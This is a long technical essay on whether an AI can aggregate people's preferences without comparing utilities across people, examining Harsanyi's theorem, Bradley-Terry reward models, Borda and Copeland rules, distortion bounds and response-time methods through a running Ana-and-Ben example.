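The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues that an AI that uses anything other than a weighted sum risks making a choice that is worse for everyone. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better.) A comment on the post gives an example that can be applied to Ana and Ben. Suppose Ana values options A, B and C at 0, 1 and 4, and Ben values them at 4, 1 and 0. The AI will face either a choice between A and B or a choice between B and C, with equal probability. If it protects whoever does worse, it picks B each time, and Ana and Ben can each expect a utility of 1. If it adds the numbers as they stand, it picks A in the first case and C in the second, and each can expect 2. Both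 would therefore prefer the AI that adds. Any k between one third and three leads to the same two picks, so the argument for a sum doesn't require knowing k in this example.

The argument fails for x and y. An AI with a k of 0.5 and one with a k of 2 both satisfy all of Harsanyi's conditions, but the first picks x and the second picks y. The Pareto condition doesn't decide between x and y because it applies only where nobody loses, and Ana and Ben disagree about them. The post starts by having people agree on a way to normalise their utility functions, which means putting them on comparable scales, and someone replying in the discussion concedes that there is no objective way to define an unbiased normalisation.

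Karni and Weymark (2024) note that the weights are positive under this form of the Pareto condition, and unique if people's utilities can vary independently. The theorem derives these weights from the AI's ranking, which is taken as given. If the AI ranks x and y equally, for instance, its k must be 0.9. Someone who already knew how the AI ought to trade Ana's evening against Ben's could calculate the weights from that, but the town lacks this knowledge. Sen also objected, in a passage that Mongin (1994) quotes, that a proper foundation for utilitarianism would need weights with an invariance property. Harsanyi's theorem concerns one fixed set of preferences, so if Ana's preferences change next year, the AI may also give her a new weight. Mongin contributed a version of the theorem that covers many possible sets of preferences.

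The conditions themselves are also open to doubt. If x and y tie, an AI that satisfies them must be indifferent between tossing a coin and giving Ana her way. Many people would think the coin fairer. A commenter on the forum post raises the same issue by imagining six people who want one slice of pie that nobody can divide. Rolling a die looks like the fair solution, but under the theorem, the AI can't prefer the roll to all six of its possible results. Greaves reports another objection, that people have authority over their own tastes but not over facts. Ana and Ben might both favour a trial of late opening because each has misjudged the odds in their own favour, and it isn't obvious that the AI should defer to such an agreement.

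### Whether gambles measure well-being

So far we have treated the values in the table as measures of how good each plan is for Ana and Ben. Sen doubted that gambles can provide such measures, and John Weymark later formalized the doubt. It concerns the differences between values on a single person's scale, so it would remain even if we knew k.

Ana's value of 0.1 for the windows came from her indifference between y for certain and a one-in-ten chance of x. But perhaps the windows would do her three tenths as much good as closing at ten, and she rates them at 0.1 only because she enjoys a long shot. Plan y would then score 0.3 + k for the good it does, and the threshold would fall from 0.9 to 0.7. If k were 0.8, the AI would recommend x based on Ana's gambles, although y would do more good.

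Ana's choices can't show which description is right. As Weymark (2004) summarises in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, any increasing transformation of a gamble-based utility function also represents the person's preferences over gambles. Averaging utilities is a convenient way to predict what Ana will choose, but the AI would make the same predictions if it then took, say, the square root of each gamble's average. The gaps between its numbers would be different. If well-being corresponds to one of these transformed scales, then the quantity Harsanyi showed the AI should add up is not well-being.

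Harsanyi couldn't see what Sen was asking for. He thought Sen was refusing to call a person's gamble-based utility their welfare while still using it to represent their interests. Greaves suggests they may have disagreed about what gives a concept its content. Harsanyi perhaps wanted a way to measure it, while Sen accepted introspection. Greaves thinks neither position is tenable as it stands, but sides with Harsanyi on the result. Before decision theory, she argues, "well-being" did not specify one precise way of measuring differences in welfare levels, so Harsanyi had no exact quantity to confuse with gamble-based utility. He was entitled to propose a meaning and then ask whether utilitarianism is true on that meaning.

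Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend Harsanyi in another way. They assume that the classical utilitarian's own ranking of gambles also satisfies Harsanyi's conditions, as Harsanyi would surely have expected, and prove that the utilities in the classical sum must then be gamble-based too. Anyone who satisfies the conditions, utilitarian or not, must therefore use a weighted sum of the same utilities.

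How much this matters to the town depends on what it has asked the AI to compare. If it wants to know how strongly people prefer one plan to another, it can define strength by gambles, and Greaves's answer is enough. If it cares about how rested Ana will feel, there is plausibly a fact about whether the windows give her a tenth or three tenths of the benefit, and her taste for long shots doesn't affect that fact. Neither defence gives a value for k. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted sum, and sets that problem aside. Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge that they do not show the weights to be equal.

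### Willingness to pay

Measuring preferences in money seems to avoid the problem, because a pound is the same amount whoever pays it. Suppose Ana would pay up to £90 to have plan x instead of y, and Ben would pay up to £150 to have y instead of x. The AI could add up the amounts for each plan and recommend y, which leads by £60.

How much someone will pay depends on what they stand to gain and on what a pound means to them:

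willingness to pay = gain on the person's own scale ÷ value of £1 on that scale

Ana gains 0.9 units from having x instead of y, so £1 is worth 0.01 units to her, assuming each pound is worth the same over these amounts. Ben gains 1 unit from having y instead of x, so £1 is worth 1/150 of a unit to him. By adding up pounds, the AI treats £1 as worth the same to both of them. One unit is then worth £100 for Ana and £150 for Ben, so k is 1.5, which is above 0.9.

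If Ben has inherited money, though, a pound may matter less to him. In general, k equals 1.5 times r, where r is the value of a pound to Ben divided by its value to Ana. If r is a half, Ben's £150 counts for as much as £75 of Ana's money, k is 0.75, and x wins. The recommendation changes when r falls below 0.6. The AI has replaced the unknown k with the unknown r, which is the comparison that Robbins objected to in the argument for taxing the rich. The AI could learn from bank statements how much money Ben has, but not how much a pound adds to his well-being compared with Ana's.

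The AI can avoid the comparison if those who gain actually pay those who lose, which Kaldor and Hicks did not require. If Ben pays Ana £100 and the town adopts y, Ana receives more than the £90 she would have given for x, and Ben pays less than y is worth to him. Both prefer this to x, so the AI can recommend it without k.

That bargain assumes that Ana starts with a right to have the bars closed at ten. If the bars instead start with a right to stay open until two, with the windows in place, Ana would have to pay Ben to accept closing at ten. He would want at least £150 and she would offer no more than £90, so the bars would stay open and she would get nothing. The town ends up with plan y in both cases, but Ana is £100 better off when she starts with the right, and no record of what she and Ben would choose or pay can show which of them should have started with it.

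## What reward models assume about people's scales

A record of settled preferences does not determine k, but real people's choices vary. If a developer shows Ana the same two chatbot answers on different days, she may not always pick the same one, and she will switch more often when she finds them about equally good. Developers who train reward models use this pattern to estimate how much better one answer is than the other.

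### From wavering to numbers

The usual tool is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the chance that person i picks answer a over answer b:

P_i(a over b) = σ(β_i × (u_i(a) − u_i(b))), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The consistency parameter β_i sets how reliably person i picks the answer with the higher utility. If two answers have equal utility, the person is equally likely to pick either. If β_i is 1 and the utilities differ by 1, the person picks the better answer 73 per cent of the time. This rises to 88 per cent for a gap of 2 and 99 per cent for a gap of 4.6.

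The formula also works in reverse. If person i picks a with probability p, then

β_i × (u_i(a) − u_i(b)) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A developer who watched Ana choose between the same two answers hundreds of times could estimate p and calculate the left-hand side. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that enough comparisons of every pair by one person would reveal that person's utilities, apart from an added constant. A person's choices between gambles can reveal nearly as much, but they leave the unit arbitrary. Wavering between answers seems to supply a unit too, the gap in utility at which someone picks the better answer 73 per cent of the time. Like the just noticeable difference, this unit seems as if it should mean the same for Ana as for Ben.

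### Strength or consistency

Suppose Ana likes gentle answers to medical questions and Ben likes blunt ones. Over many comparisons of the same two answers, Ana picks the gentle one 73 per cent of the time and Ben picks the blunt one 88 per cent of the time. The formula gives a product of 1 for Ana and 2 for Ben, so Ben seems to have twice as much at stake. But each product combines a utility gap with a consistency parameter, and many combinations fit:

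| Ana's consistency | Ana's gap | Ben's consistency | Ben's gap | Who has more at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Ben, by a factor of 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Neither |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Ana, by a factor of 4 |

Perhaps Ben cares no more than Ana but reads each answer twice, while she labels on her phone after a night shift. Comparing more pairs of answers can't tell us whether he cares more or is only more consistent, because if we multiply all of Ben's utilities by ten and divide his consistency by ten, all his choice probabilities stay the same. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) relies on this equivalence to simulate careless labellers. Doubling the noise in their choices has the same effect as halving every gap in utility, so a pair they used to label correctly 90 per cent of the time is now labelled correctly only 75 per cent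 of the time.

Giving everyone the same consistency parameter is therefore an interpersonal comparison. It implies that if Ana and Ben are equally reliable on some choice, they have equally much at stake. When each person's utilities are in units of 73 per cent reliability, the correct conversion factor in the weighted sum would be 1/β_i, but a shared parameter sets it to 1 for everyone. The standard training formula contains no β_i, which is the same as giving everyone a β of 1.

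Some developers estimate how reliable each annotator is. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (2016) describes methods that learn a reliability score for each person by assuming that everyone is trying to report the same true order. That makes sense when one answer is correct, as in a choice between two drug doses. For matters of taste, it replaces the assumption that people are equally consistent with the assumption that they have the same preferences, which is no better supported. A more recent method, MixDPO, learns how "preference sensitivities" vary across a population, according to *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). But a high sensitivity could still reflect either strong feelings or careful reading. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins* fits its own scale but does not assume that it measures annotators'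 noise, because disagreement can also come from vague tasks or legitimate differences in preference.

If utility is something beyond the pattern of choices, one row of the table is right, but the AI can't tell which from choices alone, so the unknowability reading applies. A designer could instead define strength of preference as reliability of choice. The comparison would then be testable, but Ana would by definition care less about gentle answers whenever tiredness made her choices less reliable.

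### One score for everybody

Developers rarely have hundreds of labels from one person on one pair of answers, so they pool everyone's labels. The reward model gives each answer a single score r, and training looks for the scores that minimise

loss = − Σ ln σ(r(picked answer) − r(other answer))

where the sum runs over all the labels, whoever gave them. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey, explain that this approach implicitly treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared judgement. When people really do disagree, the fit still has to settle on one order, and under ideal conditions we can say which.

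Define an answer's Borda score as the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative:

Borda(y) = average over alternatives z of P(y preferred to z)

The scores that minimise the reward model's loss rank the answers exactly by Borda score under three conditions: the developers know exactly what share of people prefer each answer to each other answer, they draw both answers in a pair independently from one fixed distribution, and the model can give each answer any score. Halpern and colleagues credit Anderson and colleagues (2009) with the closest earlier statement of this theorem, and Siththaranjan and colleagues with applying it to reward models.

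The proof is short. At the minimum, a tiny change to r(y) makes no difference to the loss, and setting the derivative to zero gives

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Borda(y)

In other words, the win rate that the scores predict for y must equal its actual win rate. If we replace r(y) on the left with a number t and hold every r(z) fixed, each term in the average increases with t, so the average does too. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher r, and the reverse holds for the same reason.

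So training applies a version of the Borda count, even if no developer chose that rule. Real reward models only approximate it, because they have to score answers that no annotator has seen, and the parameters that set one answer's score also affect the others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that this can make a simple linear reward model score an answer below one that every annotator likes less.

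Many developers clean the data before training by keeping only the majority's pick for each pair and discarding the minority's labels as noise. Halpern and colleagues report that training then follows the Copeland rule instead of Borda. Copeland ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority vote. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which the two rules pick different winners. Two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Borda counts each person's pairwise preferences, which gives red 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2, so it picks red. Copeland picks blue, because blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two.

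### A joke that offends one person in ten

Neither rule has to agree with average utility. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) has an example in which 90 per cent of users slightly prefer the second of two responses and the other 10 per cent find it offensive. We can think of them as a plain joke and a crude one:

| | Plain joke | Crude joke |
|---|---|---|
| Utility for 90 per cent of users | 0.5 | 1 |
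| Utility for 10 per cent of users | 0.5 | −10 |
| Average utility | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Share of comparisons won | 44 per cent | 56 per cent |

With a consistency of 1, the majority picks the crude joke 62 per cent of the time, because it prefers that joke by only 0.5. The minority almost never picks it. The crude joke still wins 56 per cent of all comparisons, so it has the higher Borda score, although its average utility is lower.

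We can conclude that training made a mistake only if the −10 and the 1 are on the same scale. Suppose the offended users are ten times as consistent as everyone else, and the crude joke lowers their utility by 1.05 units instead of 10.5. The choice probabilities all stay the same. But the majority's gain now adds 0.45 to the average and the minority's loss subtracts only 0.105, so the crude joke has the higher average utility. A critic judging whether the reward model has failed these users has to make the same kind of comparison as the developers did.

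Even if everyone has a consistency of 1, anonymous labels can't show that anybody is offended, because a population in which every user preferred the crude joke by 0.24 would also pick it 56 per cent of the time. Halpern and colleagues explain that, in general, pooled labels reveal the average of σ(gap), whereas average utility depends on the average gap. Because σ flattens for large gaps, the two averages can favour different options.

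### How much average utility training can lose

Gölz and colleagues asked how bad the loss can get. They define the distortion of a training method as

distortion = best achievable average utility ÷ average utility under the trained model

taken in the worst case over all populations of users, with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that the method might deliver only half of the average utility that was available. Everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, everyone has the same β, and each user gives the same number of labels.

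When each user compares only one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

if there are many possible answers. For large β this is about β/2. The proof constructs a population in which every pair of answers ties. Let β be 4.6, and suppose about 19 per cent of users get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other. The remaining users get nothing from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the others. When the special answer meets any other, the few users with a large gap and the many with a small one balance out, and each answer wins half the time. The special answer has an average utility of about 0.19 and the others about 0.08, a ratio of 2.3. But since the labels look like fair coin tosses for every pair, no method can tell which answer is special.

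How close a method comes to this limit depends on how it uses the labels. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model to maximize its worst-case win rate against rival models, without using a single score. Developers also usually keep the trained model close to the original, which limits how far it can shift towards better answers.

| Method | Limit on how far the model can move | Worst-case distortion |
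|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | With or without | D |
| Standard reward model | Without | At least about β when β is large, and at most D² |
| Standard reward model | With | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Standard reward model, with the two answers in a pair drawn in a correlated way | With | No bound |

Gölz and colleagues give an example in which a user would pick their least favourite answer over their favourite 1 per cent of the time. That makes β about 4.6, D about 2.34 and D² about 5.5, so Nash learning guarantees at least 43 per cent of the best average utility.

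The exponential result now looks less worrying. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces it to a mismatch between the answers that people compared and the answers that the original model tends to give. Without this mismatch, a version of the standard method with clipped rewards has a distortion that grows only in proportion to β, the best possible rate. The paper describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

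All these bounds assume that everyone has the same β. Suppose that the 19 per cent get only 0.1 from the special answer but choose ten times as consistently as everyone else. The labels are unchanged, but the special answer now averages 0.019 and is the worst of all. Distortion is a ratio, so it also requires a shared zero. If everyone got one more unit of utility from every answer, the ratio in the example would fall from 2.3 to about 1.1, though nobody would choose differently. The bounds therefore measure how much is lost because σ isn't a straight line, assuming that people's utilities are already comparable, and can't be used to check whether the comparison was right.

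### Telling annotators apart

More informative labels can recover some of what pooling hides. When two answers each win half of the comparisons, the annotators may all be wavering, half may firmly prefer one answer and half the other, or nobody may have a preference and they choose at random because the form doesn't allow ties. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these cases, even with unlimited data.

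Asking the same annotators twice separates the first case from the second. If annotators are evenly split between two firmly opposed camps, two chosen at random disagree half the time, but each gives the same answer when asked again. If everyone is wavering, people disagree with themselves as often as with each other. Saravanan and colleagues show that the rate of disagreement between people minus the rate at which people disagree with themselves is exactly half of what they call persistent disagreement, the variance between people in how they lean. Adding a "no preference" option reveals the third case.

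When there are three possible answers, developers may also want to know what types of annotator they have. Suppose half of one group ranks gentle over neutral over blunt, and the other half ranks them in reverse. In a second group, all six possible rankings are equally common. Both groups split evenly on every pair, but neutral is a compromise for everyone in the first group and the last choice of a third of the second. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) finds that binary comparisons generally can't identify the types. *When it comes to predicting people’s preferences* (MIT News) reports a related proof that two-way comparisons alone give no information about how preferences correlate, but rankings of three alternatives by many people do.

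*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) goes further and states that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. That seems too strong if developers can link several labels to one person. In the first group above, everyone who prefers gentle to neutral also prefers neutral to blunt, but only a third of those who prefer gentle to neutral do in the second group, so two linked comparisons per person would be enough to tell the groups apart. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the whole distribution of types.

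They add that developers could then optimise any welfare function, including ones that favour the worst off. This is true if everyone's choices follow the same formula with the same β. Otherwise, the developers would know how many people are like Ana, how many are like Ben and what each type tends to choose, but they still couldn't tell which gaps and consistencies in the table are the real ones. Saravanan and colleagues don't need to compare anyone's utilities, because persistent disagreement shows up in how often people choose each option. Those frequencies can show that a split is lasting, but not which side has more at stake.

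In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) aim to rank AI models by their average utility when users differ and each has different tasks. Each sampled user compares the same two models several times on a sampled task. They use the win rate to estimate that user's own utility gap between the models, then average the gaps across users, which avoids the problem with σ.

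How many repeats this takes depends on Δ, the smallest difference in average utility between any two models. The obvious method restricts each estimated gap to the possible range, from −1 to 1. If a user's true gap is 1, errors can only pull the estimate down, and this bias doesn't average out across users. The number of repeats then has to grow at least in proportion to 1/Δ². Aiyer and Shao remove most of the bias by estimating a gap from W wins and L losses as

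(1/β) × (H_W − H_L), where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H_0 = 0

The number of repeats then grows only with log(1/Δ), so halving Δ adds a roughly fixed number of repeats instead of quadrupling the total. They prove that no method can do better in the worst case, though one of their methods needs only a constant number of repeats on average.

This is a large improvement on one label per user, but it assumes the factor 1/β is known and the same for everyone. If Ben is twice as consistent as Ana, the method will count each unit of his gaps twice, however many times he repeats a comparison. It also assumes repeated choices are independent, but someone who sees the same two answers ten times in a row will probably remember what they picked. Developers would also have to collect repeats specially. Aiyer and Shao note that an early dataset from LM Arena, a website where users vote on pairs of chatbot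 answers, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

### Weights from sampling

Because the training loss adds up labels, someone who gives more of them has more influence. With only two answers, a and b, pooled training gives a the higher score exactly when

Σ_i n_i × (p_i − 1/2) > 0

where n_i is the number of labels from person i and p_i is the chance that this person picks a. Let a be the gentle answer. Each of Ana's labels adds 0.23 on average, and each of Ben's subtracts 0.38. If they label equally often, the blunt answer wins. If Ana labels twice as often as Ben, the gentle answer wins, although neither of them has changed their mind.

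In this sum, n_i acts as a moral weight, and p_i − 1/2 takes the place of a utility gap on a shared scale. Because p_i − 1/2 cannot exceed one half, the people offended by the crude joke had little influence. It also shrinks when someone is careless. If Ana is tired enough to halve her consistency, she picks the gentle answer only 62 per cent of the time, and each of her labels counts for about half as much as before.

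Hiring more people from one side has the same effect as having that side label more. A developer who recruits eighty people like Ana and twenty like Ben gives Ana's side four times as many labels, whether or not the chatbot's users divide that way. The developer could use survey data to reweight the labels to match the users. But matching the users is itself a choice, because the town might think that patients should count for more than other users on how to deliver a diagnosis. Gölz and colleagues assume equal numbers of labels, which give each person an equal say in one sense but don't correct for differences in consistency or settle whether an equal say is fair. The normativity reading constrains the AI here, since the developer can learn from data about who labelled what which weights are in use, but not which weights ought to be used.

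A reward model's scores also depend on which answers annotators compare. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when no set of scores can match all the observed win rates, training finds a compromise that weights each pair by how often annotators compared it. In that case, a developer can change the scores by having the same annotators compare some pairs more often.

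*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows how an answer that nobody likes best can do this. Half of the users have Ana's tastes and half have Ben's:

| | Ana's half | Ben's half | Average utility | Borda score with all three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.62 |
| Second answer | 1 | 9 | 5 | 0.55 |
| Third answer | 2 | 2 | 2 | Lowest |

With only the first two answers, the second has the higher average utility and narrowly wins. Adding the third puts the first ahead, because both halves prefer the first to the third, while Ana's half prefers the third to the second. The addition in effect shifts weight from Ben's half to Ana's, which is possible because the Borda rule violates Arrow's independence condition.

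Near-copies cause similar trouble. A language model often produces many paraphrases of one answer, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Procaccia and colleagues that adding them can change the scores of unrelated answers. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, so that another paraphrase makes little difference. The developer then has to decide how to measure the distance between two answers, which is the same problem that Hausman's 12:01 closing time raised.

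## Response times and the assumption behind every signal

Timing Ana's and Ben's choices gives a developer evidence of how strongly they prefer the answers they pick, because people tend to choose quickly when they much prefer one answer and slowly when they find the two about equally good. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, argue that response times can reveal how strongly an anonymous crowd prefers one answer on average, which choices alone can't reveal. They present this as a way around Arrow's theorem, because an AI that can measure everyone's strength of preference on one scale can add up utilities. The usual datasets for training chatbots don't include response times yet, but recording them would be very easy.

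### How a choice takes time

The argument relies on the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978 and which is now standard in psychology and neuroscience. Suppose Ana is comparing a gentle answer with a blunt one. In the model, she keeps a running total of evidence that starts at zero. Each moment adds a little evidence for the answer she prefers, plus random noise that can favour either answer. She picks the gentle answer if the total reaches an upper boundary at b, and the blunt one if it reaches a lower boundary at −b. Her response time is how long the total takes to reach either boundary.

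evidence after time t = v × t + s × B(t)

The drift v is the utility gap between the two answers. B(t) is standard Brownian motion, a random path, and s sets the size of the noise. Echenique and colleagues set s to 1 for everyone.

The boundary represents caution. *Paper-Based Assessment of the Effects of Aging on Response Time* describes it as a person's response style, with a wider boundary for people who need more information before they decide. A narrow boundary makes choices faster but lets noise cause more mistakes. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* gives the example of an experimenter telling people to hurry, which could narrow their boundaries.

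When s is 1, the model gives

chance of picking the preferred answer = σ(2bv)

average response time = (b/v) × tanh(bv), where tanh(y) = (e^y − e^−y) / (e^y + e^−y)

The first line is the Bradley–Terry formula with 2b as the consistency parameter, so choices alone determine only the product of b and v. The average time also depends on the ratio of b and v, so choices and times together determine each of them.

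For example, Ben picks the blunt answer 88 per cent of the time, so bv equals 1. He might have a gap of 2 and a boundary of 0.5, or a gap of 1 and a boundary of 1. If the model's unit of time is ten seconds, he takes 1.9 seconds on average in the first case and 7.6 in the second.

### One choice and one time per person

Echenique and colleagues consider a crowd in which each person gives one choice and one response time, and nobody records who gave which. People's gaps may differ in any way, but everyone has the same boundary. If the developers know b, they can estimate the average gap with

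estimate = average over people of z × w_b(t)

where z is 1 for someone who picks the first answer and −1 for someone who picks the second, and w_b(t) is a weight that depends on how long the person took. When b is 1, a choice made in 2.5 seconds has a weight of 3, one made in 5 seconds has a weight of about 1, and one made in 10 seconds has a weight of 0.16. After 20 seconds the weight is almost zero.

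These weights work because, for a person with a given gap v, the choice and the time are statistically independent. The average of z is tanh(bv), so if the weight averages v / tanh(bv), the product averages v. Echenique and colleagues prove that only one smooth function has this property for every gap. Their estimate averages the gaps themselves, whereas pooled choices give only an average of σ(gap). If a crude joke deeply offends one user in ten, those users will reject it almost at once, and their quick rejections can outweigh many slow choices in its favour.

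The developers can estimate the boundary from the same data. Evidence takes time to build up, so very quick responses are rarer when the boundary is wider. Echenique and colleagues prove that with enough people, the estimated boundary and the estimated average gap get arbitrarily close to their true values. When a crowd judges many different pairs, the researchers assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features and estimate the average weights by regression. The distortion that Gölz and colleagues found in choice data then falls to 1, which means no average utility is lost.

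### The test on real choices

In simulations, the new estimate kept getting more accurate as the crowd grew, while the error of a standard Bradley–Terry fit stopped falling. But the simulated people all followed the drift-diffusion model with the same boundary, so the simulations tested the estimator without testing those assumptions.

Echenique and colleagues then used an existing experiment in which people chose between a smaller sum today, from 50 cents to $9.50, and $10 after a delay of one day to one year. They kept 13,793 choices by 98 participants. They described each participant's preferences with two numbers, one for how much money mattered and one for how much delay mattered, and estimated both by fitting a separate Bradley–Terry model to that participant's choices. The target was the average of these pairs across participants. They tried to recover it from samples of up to 5,000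 choices without knowing who had made which choice.

The measure of success was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two pairs of numbers point in the same direction, meaning they imply the same trade-off between money and delay. The standard method levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994, and the method with response times reached about 0.998. This reduced the error from about 6.5 degrees to 3.6, which is a real improvement, though the standard method was already close.

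Echenique and colleagues compare only directions because the size of the target depends on the unknown boundary. They write that the experiment is "not an identification claim", since the model describes such choices only approximately. They take the result as evidence that response times carry information about the direction of average preferences even when the model is somewhat wrong.

The experiment couldn't have shown that people share a boundary, because that assumption is built into its target. It used the same consistency parameter to fit every participant's choices, so people who chose more reliably counted for more in the average, whether they cared more or were only more careful.

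### When people differ in caution

Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that a shared boundary is "tantamount" to a shared consistency parameter in the Bradley–Terry model. In an appendix, they let both gaps and boundaries vary freely. One response per person is then not enough to learn the boundaries, and they prove that the estimated boundary approaches the lowest one in the crowd. This happens because the estimate depends on the very quick responses, and the least cautious people produce nearly all of them.

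Suppose Ana labels in a hurry and has a boundary of 1, while Ben has a boundary of 2. With enough data, the method will use a boundary of 1 for both. A choice Ben makes in ten seconds should have a weight of 1.5, but the method gives it 0.16, as if he hardly minded which answer he got. The error is small when people's boundaries are close. When they aren't, Echenique and colleagues suggest grouping people by something the developer can observe, such as task, labelling website or demographic group, and estimating one boundary for each group. This helps only if people within a group are about equally cautious.

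People may also be more cautious when the stakes are higher. In *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), Jevons noted that the mind often hesitates over a choice of great importance. If Ana spends an hour deciding which treatment her mother should have, a method that assumes a fixed boundary will estimate only a slight preference between them. She might also be slow because she has a free afternoon. Echenique and colleagues mention that the model can describe someone who keeps thinking until more thought is no longer worth the time. Comparing Ana's gap with Ben's would then require knowing what a minute is worth to each of them, much as adding up pounds required knowing what a pound was worth to each person.

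*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids comparing one person's speed with another's by sorting choices into groups that should be alike in everything that affects speed except strength of preference. A group might contain one annotator's choices from one session, or choices about texts of similar complexity. Within each group, the method ranks the choices from fastest to slowest and trains a reward model to give the faster ones larger reward gaps. It uses only the order of the times, so it doesn't matter if Ben takes five times as long as Ana on every choice.

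Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with simulated response times and a random speed for each group. It matched the standard method with 61 to 83 per cent of the data. This is useful for learning which of Ana's preferences are strong by her own standards. But if Ana is quick because she cares more than Ben about everything, grouping by annotator discards that difference along with the irrelevant ones. The measure of success ignores it too, since multiplying all the true utilities by ten leaves the score unchanged. The method also fits one utility function to all the groups, so the reward model still has to merge Ana's taste for gentle answers with Ben's for blunt ones, and the response times don't determine how much weight each should get.

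### Multiplying everything by ten

A developer with a larger budget could ask Ana and Ben to judge the same pairs many times and estimate a separate boundary for each of them. That would remove the assumption of equal caution, but the noise would still be a problem. With noise of size s, the two formulas become

chance of picking the preferred answer = σ(2bv/s²)

average response time = (b/v) × tanh(bv/s²)

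If Ana's utility gap, boundary and noise were all multiplied by ten, her total evidence would be ten times as large at every moment. The boundary would also be ten times as far away, so she would reach the same boundary at the same time. In the formulas, bv and s² both grow a hundredfold and b/v doesn't change. Every choice and response time stays the same, not only the averages.

The data therefore reveal v and b only relative to s. *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* describes the drift and the noise as jointly setting a signal-to-noise ratio. Psychologists usually fix s at 0.1 or 1, but *Systematic Parameter Reviews in Cognitive Modeling* notes that the value is arbitrary and that researchers may instead estimate s and fix something else. The choice of what to fix doesn't affect the conclusions about one person, but it can change them when researchers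 compare people. *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* reports a reanalysis of an experiment with a related model, in which the link between one parameter and people's results on another task changed sign depending on what the researchers held fixed.

The same thing can happen to Ana and Ben. Suppose that, over hundreds of repeats, Ana picks the gentle answer 73 per cent of the time and takes 2.3 seconds on average, while Ben picks the blunt one 88 per cent of the time and takes 7.6 seconds. Both of these accounts fit everything they do:

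| What the developer assumes is equal | Ana's noise | Ana's boundary | Ana's gap | Ben's noise | Ben's boundary | Ben's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Boundary | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ana and Ben have the same amount at stake if their noise is equal, but Ana has twice as much at stake as Ben if their boundaries are equal.

The response times do rule out the possibility that Ana and Ben have the same noise and the same boundary. If they did, Ben's gap would have to be twice Ana's to explain his choices, and he would be slightly quicker than she is, but he takes three times as long. So the developer can learn that they differ in noise, boundary or both, but not which. Echenique and colleagues state that response times determine the scale of utility. This is true once everyone's noise is 1, but that condition is itself an interpersonal comparison.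 A developer could make it true by definition, but then the AI would be comparing only how clearly people can tell two answers apart.

### The same-conversion assumption

List shows that any other signal raises the same problem. He supposes that an observer has a perfect record of people's choices between gambles and can also measure something else, such as facial expressions, heartbeat, brain activity or what people say about their pleasure and pain. One of his examples, from a 1972 article by the philosopher Ilmar Waldner, is how spontaneously someone chooses when they have to pick one of two options, which is close to response time.

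Let g_i(x, y) be the signal that person i gives when option x replaces option y. The same-conversion assumption is that a single increasing function ψ turns everybody's gaps into signals:

g_i(x, y) = ψ(u_i(x) − u_i(y)), for every person i

If this is true and Ana and Ben give the same signal, they have the same gap. A developer who multiplied Ana's utilities by ten would have to change ψ to keep her signals the same. Ben's signals come from the same ψ, so the developer would also have to multiply his utilities by ten, and the ratio between their gaps would not change. Comparisons of units therefore have definite answers. In the same way, a signal of how well off people are would settle comparisons of levels, and a signal that showed only whether they felt pleasure or pain would give their utilities a shared zero.

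Without the assumption, the developer can multiply Ana's utilities by ten and suppose that each unit produces a tenth as much signal. Nothing observable changes, so the evidence again fails to determine how her utilities compare with other people's.

Data can refute part of the assumption. A person's choices between gambles show the relative sizes of their gaps, so the developer can check whether signals grow with gaps in the same pattern for everyone. If Ana's signals are proportional to her gaps and Ben's are proportional to the square root of his, no choice of units will make one function fit both. List's ideal case assumes that people pass this check. But two people can pass it and still convert utility into signals at different rates, and the AI needs to know those rates to find k.

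### Three attitudes to the assumption

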